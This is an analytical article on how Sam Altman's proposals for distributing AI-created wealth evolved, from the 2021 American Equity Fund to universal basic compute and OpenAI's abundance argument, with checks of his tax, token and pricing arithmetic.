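# How Sam Altman's proposals for sharing AI wealth changed after "Moore's Law for Everything"

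## The 2021 plan to tax companies and land

Sam Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Since 2021 he has proposed several ways to share the wealth he expects artificial intelligence to create. He made the early proposals personally, while a later one, the Public Wealth Fund of April 2026, came from OpenAI. The fund would give all US citizens a stake in AI-driven growth (Fortune, 2026).

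Altman published his first detailed plan on 16 March 2021 in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). He wrote it in his own name and offered it as a conversation starter. The following year, the research centre GovAI held a seminar on the essay and published the discussion as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Altman told the audience that his technological forecasts might be better than average, but that his economic and policy forecasts were "probably bad".

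The plan rests on Altman's expectation that once software can think, income and power will move from labour to capital across most kinds of work. Training a capable AI model takes a great deal of money and expertise, but running it costs very little. In a June 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, Altman gave the example of a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and must now compete with a few cents' worth of electricity. The lawyer loses bargaining power to the owner of the model.

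Altman thought that progressive income taxes had already done a poor job of reducing inequality and would do a much worse one as wages became less important. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution who responded to him at the GovAI seminar, agreed with this part. Gale said that the American income tax had come to fall more on wages and less on capital, so raising more money through it would mean taxing work more heavily. Altman concluded that governments should tax assets directly. He chose companies and land, which he expected to be the two main sources of wealth.

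### Cheaper goods or more money

Altman wrote that people can afford a good life if they get more money or if prices fall. The title "Moore's Law for Everything" refers to falling prices. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips double in power for the same price about every two years, and Altman asked readers to imagine the price of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. He argued that labour makes up much of the cost of most goods, so cheap machine labour should make them cheap.

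The two routes depend on each other in the essay. Altman warned that redistribution alone would fail if housing, healthcare and higher education kept getting more expensive, as they had for decades while televisions and computers got cheaper. He also expected falling prices to let people buy more with whatever payment they received. The routes are still worth separating, because his later proposals rely on one or the other and the evidence for each differs. Gale doubted that the price route would reach every sector at the same speed. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, and healthcare and education also depend heavily on human contact. Klein's doubt was political, because he saw housing as mainly a zoning problem, which better software does not solve.

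### How the American Equity Fund would work

Altman proposed a national fund, the American Equity Fund, funded by two annual taxes. Every company above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of its market value in shares, most easily by issuing new ones. Every owner of private land would pay 2.5% of the land's value in dollars. Each year, the Fund would distribute both dollars and shares to every citizen over 18, to spend on whatever they liked.

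Congress would phase the tax in, starting with small distributions, and the full 2.5% would apply only once GDP had grown by 50% after the law passed. Nobody could sell, pledge or borrow against future distributions, because otherwise some people would sell a lifetime of payments for a lump sum and the wealth would concentrate again. Altman put no similar limit on shares already received, so a person short of money could presumably sell them the same day. A constitutional amendment would set the range of allowed tax rates, to stop voters from awarding themselves more and more money. Altman wanted the company tax to stay well below the average growth rate of the companies paying it.

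Parts of this plan predate the 2021 essay. In November 2017, Altman's short blog post *American Equity* proposed giving every adult citizen a yearly share of US GDP, starting at a few hundred dollars and rising to a long-run target of 10–20% of GDP. The post already used the language of ownership and promised a floor with no ceiling, but its only mention of funding was a footnote about taxing capital and labour at the same rates. The 2021 essay added a source of funding and replaced the claim on the country's output with actual shares in its companies.

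### Where the $13,500 comes from

Altman estimated that a decade later each adult would receive about $13,500 a year. He assumed that US companies, then worth about $50 trillion, and private land, worth about $30 trillion, would both double in value over ten years. He also assumed that the tax would then reduce their value by 15%, because buyers pay less for an asset that is taxed every year.

| | Companies | Land | Total |
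|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult (250 million) | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |
| Form of payment | shares | dollars | |

The headline figure follows from the plan's own assumptions, but only about $5,100 of it would be cash. The other $8,500 or so would be in shares, whose price can fall.

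The estimate's assumptions are weaker than its arithmetic. The calculation taxes all $50 trillion of company value, although the Fund would exempt companies below the threshold. It also applies the full rate after ten years, but the phase-in might take longer because it depends on the economy growing by 50%. Altman noted that the US economy had taken 13 years to grow that much up to 2019. At that pace, the full rate would arrive three years too late for his estimate, so it already assumes some acceleration from AI. He also divided the money among all adults in America but promised it only to citizens, who are fewer, so each would get slightly more than he estimated.

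The 15% matters most, and Altman did not derive it. Saez and Zucman (2021), two Berkeley economists, estimated the effect of a similar tax in *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock*, which they finished less than four weeks after the essay came out. Like Altman's, their tax is a yearly tax on company value that firms can pay in new shares, but the rate is 0.2%, less than a tenth of his. In a July revision, they estimated that it would lower prices by 5%, which is the 0.2% tax rate divided by the 4% rate at which investors discount future income.

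That shortcut works only for small taxes, because the tax owed falls along with the asset's price. For a larger tax, the same model gives a fall of *t*/(*r* + *t*), where *t* is the tax rate and *r* the discount rate. With *t* at 2.5% and *r* at 4%, asset values drop by about 38%, and the payment comes to roughly $9,800 if the rest of Altman's calculation is unchanged. For values to drop by only 15%, investors would have to discount the future at about 14% a year. The lower payment doesn't rule out the plan, and faster growth could more than make up the difference, but $13,500 looks optimistic for the growth that Altman assumed.

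### Ownership as well as cash

The plan combined ownership with cash from the start, though many readers took it for a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*, a summary of CNBC's report on the essay, ran under a headline about "a $13,500-a-Year Basic Income". Like a UBI, the Fund would pay every adult citizen, regardless of wealth or work. But a basic income is normally a set amount of cash, and the Fund's payment would vary with the value of companies and land and come mostly in shares. Altman was backing a study of cash payments in those years, yet he told Klein that UBI was "a small part of the solution" and that owning a slice of the important assets was better than a fixed monthly sum.

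Altman's case for shares over cash was partly psychological. At the GovAI seminar, he said that people given $3,000 will resent Jeff Bezos when Amazon rises 25% the next year, whereas people given one Amazon share will be pleased. He estimated that about half of Americans own no shares or land, and thought a capitalist society could not last long that way. Gale was less enthusiastic. He saw little difference between shares and cash in the short run, though he said people might be more inclined to save shares, which over ten or twenty years could build up assets in households that have none. That effect depends on recipients keeping their shares, and the poorest would have the most reason to sell.

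Altman's more practical argument for collecting the tax in shares was that companies can disguise their profits, defer them or book them abroad, whereas a listed company's market value is public. Paying in new shares also costs the company no cash. Saez and Zucman added that a tax on value reaches firms such as Amazon and Tesla years before a profits tax does, because investors price in market power long before large profits arrive.

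The land tax has a different justification, which Altman took from Henry George, an American political economist of the late 1800s. A plot in a city centre is valuable because of the employers, railway lines and restaurants around it. The landowner built none of those, so George thought it fair for society to take back the value it had created. The supply of land is also fixed, and nobody can move it abroad. Altman expected the tax to lower land prices somewhat, and he welcomed that because cheaper land is easier to buy and less attractive to speculators.

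The land tax would move cash from adults who own more land than average to those who own less. On Altman's figures, the average adult would hold land worth $204,000, and the 2.5% tax on that would equal the $5,100 payment.

### Objections

The company tax would dilute shareholders, because each new share given to the Fund would make every existing share a smaller part of the company. Saez and Zucman call this a gradual "socialization" of corporate wealth, and at their proposed rate of 0.2% it would take ten years to move 2% of a company. At Altman's 2.5%, a founder who never sold a share would own about 78% of the original stake after ten years and half of it after 27. Altman argued that growth would offset the dilution. If companies double in value over the decade, then even with the 15% fall and ten years at the full rate, $100 of shares would become about $132, compared with $200 without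 the tax.

A tax on market value gives companies a reason to return money to shareholders instead of reinvesting it, since cash that has left the company no longer counts towards its value. Altman raised this problem himself and called it larger than the risk of firms moving abroad, but he left it unsolved. Saez and Zucman found a related flaw in their own version of the tax, because firms would borrow more and issue less stock. They suggested taxing corporate bonds as well.

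The standard complaint against wealth taxes is that wealth is hard to value. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites research by the economists Smith, Zidar and Zwick, who found that less than half of top wealth is held in securities with clear market prices. Altman avoided much of this problem by proposing to tax companies instead of people. Gale objected at the seminar that taxing only some assets would encourage people to move their money into gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a tax on individuals' wealth would be great but too hard to administer. He was not very worried about people buying yachts, because yachts do not compound in value as companies do.

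Private companies have no daily share price, and a tax on listed firms alone would encourage others to stay private. Altman would let private companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue accumulate the tax they owed in equity for a limited number of years until they listed. A tax of 2.5% of a company's shares can be collected without valuing the company. But he would let firms that stayed private for a long time pay in cash, which would require a valuation.

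Land would still have to be valued. Altman suggested using either federal assessors or the local governments that already assess property. If too many sales in an area came in far from the official estimates, the authorities would reassess every property there. He conceded that separating the value of land from the buildings on it might be too difficult, in which case the tax would cover both at a lower rate. Much of George's argument would not apply to that combined tax, since the owner did pay for the building. Owners would also need cash to pay the tax, because they could not hand over 2.5% of their land. Saez and Zucman blame this shortage of ready cash for much of the dislike of property taxes and for part of the demise of wealth taxes in Europe. Altman proposed no relief for owners with valuable land and small incomes.

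Altman had a better answer for companies that move abroad. He proposed a "simple test" based on the share of revenue that a company earns in America. When someone in the seminar audience asked how that could be simple for a firm like Alphabet, Altman answered that companies already report revenue by region. He called a single worldwide rate "probably a pipe dream". Gale thought the international problem could be solved, and Saez and Zucman had worked out a version in which a company listed in a tax haven that made 80% of its sales in the G20 countries would owe 80% of the normal tax.

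Altman did not discuss whether Congress may levy such taxes. The US Constitution requires any "direct" tax to fall on the states in proportion to their populations. Lawyers disagree about whether a tax on company value is direct, but a tax on land is the textbook example. Under the rule, two states with equal populations would have to pay equal amounts even if land in one were worth twice as much, so a flat 2.5% tax on land would break it. Altman's constitutional amendment could have dealt with this, but he proposed it only to limit the rates, and he expected ordinary legislation to launch the Fund. Later supporters of taxes paid in shares have been more careful about the population rule. The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, describes the tax in Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 plan for AI companies as an excise, which the rule does not cover.

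Klein's more basic objection was that the plan requires the government to tax the owners of capital and land much more heavily, even though Altman himself expects AI to make them more powerful. Altman replied that handing out shares transfers some power over time. Klein answered that the power would have to shift first, or the law would never pass. The essay's only explanation of how it would pass is that Altman expected the Fund to be so popular that politicians who backed it early would benefit. He did not defend that for long in the interview, and told Klein that if there was a big bug in his thinking, this was likely it.

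## From a cash income to a share of computing power

Altman was interested in universal basic income before he proposed the American Equity Fund. In January 2016, when he was president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he announced in a blog post, *Basic Income* (2016), that he wanted to fund a study of it. He expected technology to eliminate traditional jobs while creating massive new wealth, and was fairly confident that some form of basic income would eventually follow at a national scale. There was little evidence on how Americans would respond, so he wanted a researcher to find out whether people would sit around and play video games or create new things, whether they would be happy, and whether they would create more economic value than they received.

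Y Combinator first planned a pilot in Oakland, California. Fortune (2016) reported that it would cover fewer than 100 people for six to twelve months. OpenResearch, a nonprofit laboratory that Altman founded, ran the main study, according to The 19th (2024). The Asia Business Daily reports that he raised $60 million for the study, including $14 million of his own.

### The OpenResearch cash study

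From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. After all the participants had enrolled, the researchers randomly assigned them to the two groups. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in parts of Texas and Illinois, including Dallas and Chicago, and had household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty level. Their household incomes had averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised them by around 40%. That payment came to $12,000 a year, close to the $13,500 that Altman had estimated for the American Equity Fund, although the study paid entirely in cash.

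*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2026) found that people who received the $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and that their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, it brought in about 28 cents less from other sources.

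Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. They became more interested in starting a business, but the researchers found no significant increase in the number who did. Nor did recipients find better jobs or complete significantly more degrees. The results over three years give little support to Altman's hope that recipients might create more value than they received. Some benefits went to other people in the household. Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found in *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* that these people were more likely to take up education or training, and OpenResearch reported that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely.

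Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that recipients spent at least $300 a month more than the control group, mostly on housing, food and cars. Their savings and other assets may have grown a little, but their debts grew too, so their net worth barely changed. Standard economic theory predicts that people will save much of a temporary payment, but these households did not. This is the study's most relevant finding to the choice between cash and ownership, because it suggests that poorer households will not turn a cash income into wealth by themselves. It also suggests that many of them would sell any shares they were free to sell.

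Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that recipients' stress and food security improved greatly at first, but the improvements did not last. Recipients used more hospital, emergency and dental care, yet their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year. Their general well-being rose in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

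Many reporters concluded that a guaranteed income makes people less productive. Gerena (2024), who runs a nonprofit that distributes cash, disputes that reading in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, but accepts that recipients worked slightly fewer hours. That reduction matters a good deal for the cost of a basic income today, but it would matter much less in the economy Altman expects, where machines do most of the work. The study could not test that economy, or a payment that is permanent, national and funded by taxes. The newsletter writer Nicolle Weeks makes the same point about basic income pilots generally in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* (2026).

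### A slice of GPT-7

In May 2024, the hosts of the *All-In* podcast asked Altman about the study. According to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, he said the results would come out "very soon" and that he still believed people would make good decisions if you simply gave them money. But he said that 2016 was a long time ago, and that he wondered whether there was something better than the traditional idea of UBI now that he had seen some of the ways AI was developing.

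His alternative was universal basic compute. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, and everyone would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", though GPT-7 did not yet exist. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to someone doing cancer research. Altman was thinking aloud, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him as saying "I wonder" three times in two sentences. He did not say how large a slice would be or who would provide it, and the hosts moved on to his brief dismissal from OpenAI.

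Altman publicly attributed his move away from cash to the development of AI. The disappointing results may also have influenced him if he knew them privately, but they had not been published when he spoke on the podcast. OpenResearch dates *Does Income Affect Health?* to 21 July 2024, more than two months later, and the employment paper also came out that July.

### One trillion tokens each

Altman mentioned a "compute budget" in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* and described the idea more fully that July on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, This Past Weekend (*#599*, 2025). Von asked how people would get by if a few companies owned the AI and everyone else merely used it. Altman offered two guesses. In one, everybody gets a model like GPT-7 for free, and using it makes people so productive that it doesn't matter who owns the computers. In the other, AI systems discover new cures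 and new kinds of energy, and most of the value goes to the "cluster owners", the companies that own the data centres, so society would need a new way to share it.

For that second case he preferred "universal basic wealth" to universal basic income. He was still "kind of excited" about UBI, but he thought that people need a say in the future and that living on a dividend from AI would not feel good or be good for them. He said that instead of a monthly cheque he would want an ownership share in whatever AI creates, which could grow in value.

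He then gave an example in tokens, the small units of text in which companies measure and bill AI use. In his example, the world generates 20 quintillion tokens a year. The normal market would get 12 quintillion, and the world's 8 billion people would divide the other 8 quintillion equally. They could sell their tokens or pool them, perhaps for an art project. Altman said this would give each person 1 trillion tokens a year. He called the idea crazy and possibly bad, but thought someone should look into it.

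His arithmetic is off by a factor of 1,000. Eight quintillion tokens divided among 8 billion people is 1 billion each. Giving everyone 1 trillion would require setting aside 8 sextillion.

| | Using Altman's total | Using Altman's share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to divide | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10²¹ |
| Tokens per person per year | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| Time for OpenAI's heaviest user to spend them | about 7 hours | 10 months |

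The last row uses a figure that Altman gave in mid-2026. OpenAI's top token user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*. A trillion tokens would therefore be a huge allowance for almost anyone else. A billion would be generous for casual use but small for someone running AI agents all day.

Altman's slip matters little, because he was making up round numbers on a comedy podcast. The larger problem is that a number of tokens is a poor measure of wealth. Axios also reports that OpenAI's top user had needed only about 100,000 tokens a month some six years earlier. At that rate, even the smaller allowance would have lasted more than 800 years. Tokens also differ in quality. Altman explained in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit* that their cost depends on the size of the model and how much reasoning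 it does.

### What a token would sell for

Anyone selling spare tokens would compete with the AI companies. Buyers would have no reason to pay more than a company charges for the same model, so the company's price would cap the resale price. Competition between companies pushes the company's price down towards the cost of running the model, while a shortage of chips or electricity pushes it up.

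Altman's split would change who gets paid for 40% of the world's computing power, without adding to the total. If the world produces *Q* tokens a year at an average price *p*, the market value of each person's allotment is 0.4 × *p* × *Q* ÷ 8 billion. If the world's tokens sold for $1 trillion a year, each person's allotment would be worth $50. For an allotment to replace a basic income of $12,000 a year, the amount in the study, the tokens would have to sell for $240 trillion a year, roughly twice what the world economy now produces, though Altman was imagining a much richer world.

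Cheaper AI makes this harder. If the price of a token falls by 90%, a fixed number of tokens sells for a tenth as much. People who sell their tokens to pay the rent then lose most of that income, although each token still does the same work for people who use it. A fixed percentage of the world's capacity would keep its value if AI use grew at least tenfold as the price fell to a tenth. Use has grown very quickly so far, and in mid-2026 Altman called cost a "huge issue" for customers, so people could certainly have sold their tokens then. On *All-In*, though, he had said he hoped for a high level of intelligence "too cheap to meter". If OpenAI achieves that, the allotment will have no resale value.

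### A right to use AI is not a share in its profits

Altman described the slice of GPT-7 as a way to "own part of the productivity", but a right to use a computer is a different kind of asset from a share in the company that owns it. A shareholder has a claim on the company's future profits, usually has a vote, and gains when investors expect those profits to grow. Someone with a yearly token allotment gets this year's tokens and has to wait for next year's, so the allotment lacks the compounding that Altman said he wanted.

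The difference matters most in the scenario that led him to the idea. If a cluster owner uses its computers to discover a cancer drug, the profit comes from the patent. A person who sold tokens to that company would receive only their market price. Competition among companies to find the drug might raise that price and pass some of the gain to token sellers, but very little would reach them if one company dominated. The company's shareholders would benefit directly from the patent profit.

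Altman also left out who would supply the tokens. Governments could order AI companies to hand over 40% of their output, which would amount to a very heavy tax in kind on their sales. Alternatively, governments could buy the tokens with tax money and give them away, which would provide AI companies with an enormous guaranteed customer. OpenAI has a large interest in which option is chosen. Altman said at the BlackRock summit that its business was fundamentally going to look like selling tokens, with people buying intelligence "on a meter" as they buy electricity. *Why 'Universal Basic Compute' Is a Solution to Economic Inequality* (Rydon, 2024), by an outside advocate, proposes drawing on decentralised networks of hardware, but Rydon co-founded Aethir, a company in that business.

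The global version would also be harder to enact. Congress could create the American Equity Fund by passing a law, but no government could compel the world's AI companies to supply 8 billion people with computing power.

### Compute or cash

The best argument for giving people compute is that it would give them a part in production. Altman wanted the allotment to let "massively distributed human ingenuity" decide what AI is for, rather than a few companies. The Asia Business Daily mentions the further concern that if AI becomes scarce and expensive, the rich could buy up most of the access and pull further ahead. An equal allotment would guarantee everyone some access.

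*Controlling the capital after AGI*, by Trammell and Ho (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI, gives a more general version of the argument. It describes a common worry that a basic income leaves citizens dependent on the goodwill of a state and of companies that no longer need their labour. Giving people capital might be safer, because they may save too little of a cash payment, concentrated ownership could threaten everyone's political freedom, and the state may be able to invest more cheaply than individuals can. These reasons favour shares more than compute. A token allotment does not help people save if they have to use or sell it within the year, and the same companies still own the machines. Trammell and Ho also caution against fatalism, since rich countries already make large transfers to retired and disabled people whose labour employers value little.

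The standard economic argument for cash is that people can use it to buy what the government would have provided, or something else. A critic of basic income writing for Econlib accepts this argument but still rejects UBI. Weeks puts it more bluntly: "You can't pay rent with compute." The right to resell answers part of her objection, but it also weakens Altman's case. Most people short of money will sell their tokens if selling is easy, and they will end up with the cheque that he thought would make them unhappy. If selling is difficult, they will be poorer than if they had received cash. The OpenResearch recipients' gain in well-being was temporary, which fits his doubts about cheques, but nobody has tested whether people given compute would be any happier.

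Weeks also worries about power. She argues that voters can debate and change a cash benefit run by an elected legislature, and that recipients can spend it on a campaign against the people who fund it. A benefit that runs through AI companies' infrastructure would make people customers more than citizens. TechSpot raised a similar concern in 2024 about OpenAI controlling universal basic compute. People would be less dependent if a public agency let them spend their allotment with any provider than if they received credits for ChatGPT, but they would still need some AI company to honour the tokens.

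### Altman's retreat from basic income

On 30 April 2026, Altman told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. Weeks quotes him as preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". According to The Asia Business Daily, he still thought a fixed cash payment could be useful, but not enough once AI upsets the balance between labour and capital. The OpenResearch results, public for almost two years by then, could have influenced him, but the reason in that report is again about AI.

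Altman's retreat was smaller than it sounded. He had already preferred ownership to a fixed monthly sum in 2021, and every later version kept that preference and the principle that everyone should receive something whose value rises with AI. But he lost much of his earlier confidence in cash. His compute proposals also had nothing like the 2021 plan's tax rates, phase-in or dollar estimate, and by April 2026 he was leaving open even what people would own. OpenAI had been more definite earlier that month, when it proposed a Public Wealth Fund.

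## Cheap and abundant AI as the means of sharing

While Altman was suggesting universal basic compute in interviews, he was also writing that AI's benefits could spread without handing anything out, if AI became cheap enough for everyone to buy as much as they need. He developed this idea, which extends the part of his 2021 essay about falling prices, in three essays on his personal blog between September 2024 and June 2025. None of them proposes a tax rate, a fund or a payment.

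### Three essays on abundance

In "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024), Altman treated unequal access to AI as a supply problem. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* quotes his warning that without enough infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource that people fight wars over and "mostly a tool for rich people". His solution was to make computing power cheap and abundant, which takes a lot of energy and chips. He expected a future in which "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now" (quoted in Losey, 2024).

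Altman was more cautious in *Three Observations* (February 2025). He wrote that technology usually makes people healthier and richer on average, but that "increasing equality does not seem technologically determined". He thought the balance of power between capital and labour could "easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. He was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", but could also see many ways in which "relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible" would be enough. He published the essay on his own blog but wrote much of it as "we", speaking for OpenAI.

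In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman argued that developers should first solve alignment, which means reliably getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear. He also expected the world to get richer so quickly that it could consider policies it never could before, but he didn't name any.

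That reverses the order of the 2021 plan, in which Congress would pass the law early and payments would rise as the economy grew. Klein objected that power would have to shift before such a law could pass. Waiting strengthens his objection because it gives the owners of AI more time to gain power.

All three essays rely on roughly the same chain of events. Companies build more power plants, chip factories and data centres, so AI gets cheaper. More people then use it for more things and produce more as a result. The gains reach almost everyone through better work, new businesses and lower prices. There is good evidence that AI has become cheaper and that people use more of it. Altman gave much less support for the claim that the gains will reach almost everyone, though those gains would have to take the place of a payment.

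### A tenfold fall every year

Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, a trend he called "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law.

| Rate of price fall | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|
| Halving every two years (the 2021 essay) | 32-fold |
| Halving every 18 months (Moore's law in *Three Observations*) | about 100-fold |
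| Tenfold every year (a given level of AI) | 10 billion-fold |

The last figure applies only to a fixed level of AI. It implies that the abilities of a 2025 model would be practically free in 2035, but it doesn't predict the price of the best model in 2035. The price also can't fall forever. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to approach the cost of electricity once machines can build data centres. He said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, and that much electricity costs about a two-hundredth of a cent at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

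Altman illustrated the tenfold rule by saying that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but published prices don't support this. OpenAI's *GPT-4* price page lists the older model at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, which Microsoft also charged from April 2023. GPT-4o cost $5 and $15 in July 2024, according to VentureBeat. The claim instead fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model whose prices appear in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024).

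| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Fall since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $30 | $60 | |
| GPT-4o | $5 | $15 | 6-fold and 4-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold and 100-fold |

Altman presumably meant GPT-4o mini, since 150 is midway between 100 and 200. The slip barely weakens his argument, because GPT-4o mini was nearly as good as GPT-4. It scored 82% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 86%. OpenAI also reported that users preferred the smaller model's chat answers to GPT-4's.

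His general rate also seems fairly accurate. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run AI models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price at the time. Among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Altman's figure is at the top of that range, but even a fivefold annual fall would compound to about 10 million-fold over ten years.

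In the same study, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the largest part of the fall in AI prices to more efficient algorithms, which cut costs about threefold a year, and less to cheaper hardware and competition. More data centres were therefore not the main reason that prices fell, though they may still be necessary to prevent shortages as demand grows.

### The best models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most capable models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Newer models are often larger, and they use more tokens because they write out much more reasoning before they answer. Keeping up with the best models therefore costs more each year, even as a fixed level of AI gets cheaper. This is a serious problem for treating cheap AI as equal access, because a freelance programmer gains little from a nearly free copy of last year's model if competitors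 can afford this year's.

Average prices fell again in 2026. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, showing that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, down 41% from a peak in March. Price cuts explain part of the drop, but businesses were also moving to cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, so the average exaggerates how much cheaper the best models became. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, showed in May that the list price of OpenAI's flagship model had fallen and then risen again.

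Cheaper models have become good enough for much ordinary work, which helps Altman's case. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, put mid-tier models at about 90% of flagship capability for one-sixth of the cost. The missing 10% may not matter for drafting a letter, but it could decide who wins a contract or finds a drug first.

Some of the 2026 discount may not last. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that the cost of renting AI chips rose that year while token prices plunged, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war. He concluded that sustained profits were unlikely soon. Higher rents do not prove that each token costs more to produce, since better software gets more tokens out of the same chip. But if investors are subsidizing tokens, prices could rise when those investors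 seek a return.

Usage grew as prices fell, as Altman had predicted. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) cites Ramp data showing that businesses used more tokens in August and September while their spending on them stayed flat. This is encouraging for the distribution of AI's benefits, because the savings went to customers rather than to AI companies. But these customers are firms, and their savings go to their owners unless competition forces the firms to lower prices or raise wages.

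AI use is also very uneven. Roytburg reports that the top 1% of firms on Ramp's platform spend about $7,200 per employee per month on AI. Over a year, that is more than six times the $13,500 that Altman once hoped to pay each adult.

### Will cheap models catch up?

Neil Thompson, who directs MIT's FutureTech group and co-wrote *The Price of Progress*, is more optimistic about small budgets. His *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares the best AI models with a "meek" model on a budget of $1,000 a year. Extra spending buys a large lead at first, but each further increase helps less. Within a few years, the meek model improves as fast as the best ones and then faster, so the gap narrows. He expects this to make AI capabilities much more widely available.

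*Three Observations* contains an argument for Thompson's view and one against it. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If the logarithm is base 10, each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence, so a model with a thousandth of another's resources is only three units behind it, however large the resources of both are.

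But Altman also wrote that the value of each additional unit of intelligence grows faster than exponentially. An exponential function of log *R* is a power of *R*, so value would eventually grow faster than any fixed power of spending. Three more units of intelligence could then cost a thousand times as much but be worth far more than a thousand times as much. Altman used this claim to explain why investment would keep growing. Such growth in value would also give the largest spenders an advantage. He told the BlackRock summit that someone might one day spend billions of dollars of computing on a single valuable problem, according to Rev's transcript. Everyone could still benefit if the result were a cheap cure, but that would depend on who owned it and what they charged.

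### How OpenAI adopted the idea

OpenAI made access part of its corporate message in January 2026, when it wrote in *AI for self empowerment* (2026) that every individual, business and country needs ways of accessing "their own slice of compute". Altman had used almost the same phrase in 2024 for something people could use, sell or donate. OpenAI's document instead offers the free version of ChatGPT, which carries advertising and can't be resold.

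When Altman compared AI to a metered utility at the BlackRock summit in March, he also warned about shortages. If there isn't enough AI, he said, either the price rises and AI goes to rich people, or society makes "central planning decisions" about who gets it, which he thinks almost always go badly. He preferred to "flood the market". This fits poorly with his token example from the previous summer, because reserving 40% of the world's tokens for equal division would also be a central planning decision.

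Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, made the fullest corporate case for this idea in July in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). She wrote that abundance is part of both the company's mission and the "economic engine" of its business. In her account, better and cheaper models attract more users, whose payments fund investment that makes the models better and cheaper again. OpenAI had just cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Luna still cost more per token than GPT-4o mini had two years earlier, though it is a far more capable model.

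Friar reported more than one billion active users and more than two million business customers. Few technologies have reached so many people so quickly, and much of that access is free. But the number of users doesn't measure how much each one gains. In January, OpenAI had reported that a typical power user consumes seven times as much computing power as a typical user, and described a gap between what AI can do and the value most people get from it.

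OpenAI also has a commercial interest in equating broad benefit with broad use. Axios made a similar point about "The Intelligence Age", which Altman published while OpenAI was reportedly raising about $6 billion. But the company went beyond access in April 2026, when it published a policy paper that Fortune (2026) described as rethinking everything from taxes to the length of the workday.

### Whether access can replace income

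A hypothetical household, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows what cheap AI can and cannot do. The household starts with an income of 100 and spends all of it, half on goods whose price AI then cuts to a tenth. Its rent doubles, and all other prices stay the same.

| | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Goods that AI makes cheaper | 50 | 5 |
| Rent | 30 | 60 |
| Everything else | 20 | 20 |
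| Total | 100 | 85 |

If the household still earns 100, it has 15 left over and is better off. If its wages fall to 60, it is 25 short. Making AI even cheaper would hardly help, because the household would still need 80 if all the AI-made goods were free. Rent matters much more. If it had stayed at 30, the household would need only 55 and could live on its reduced wages.

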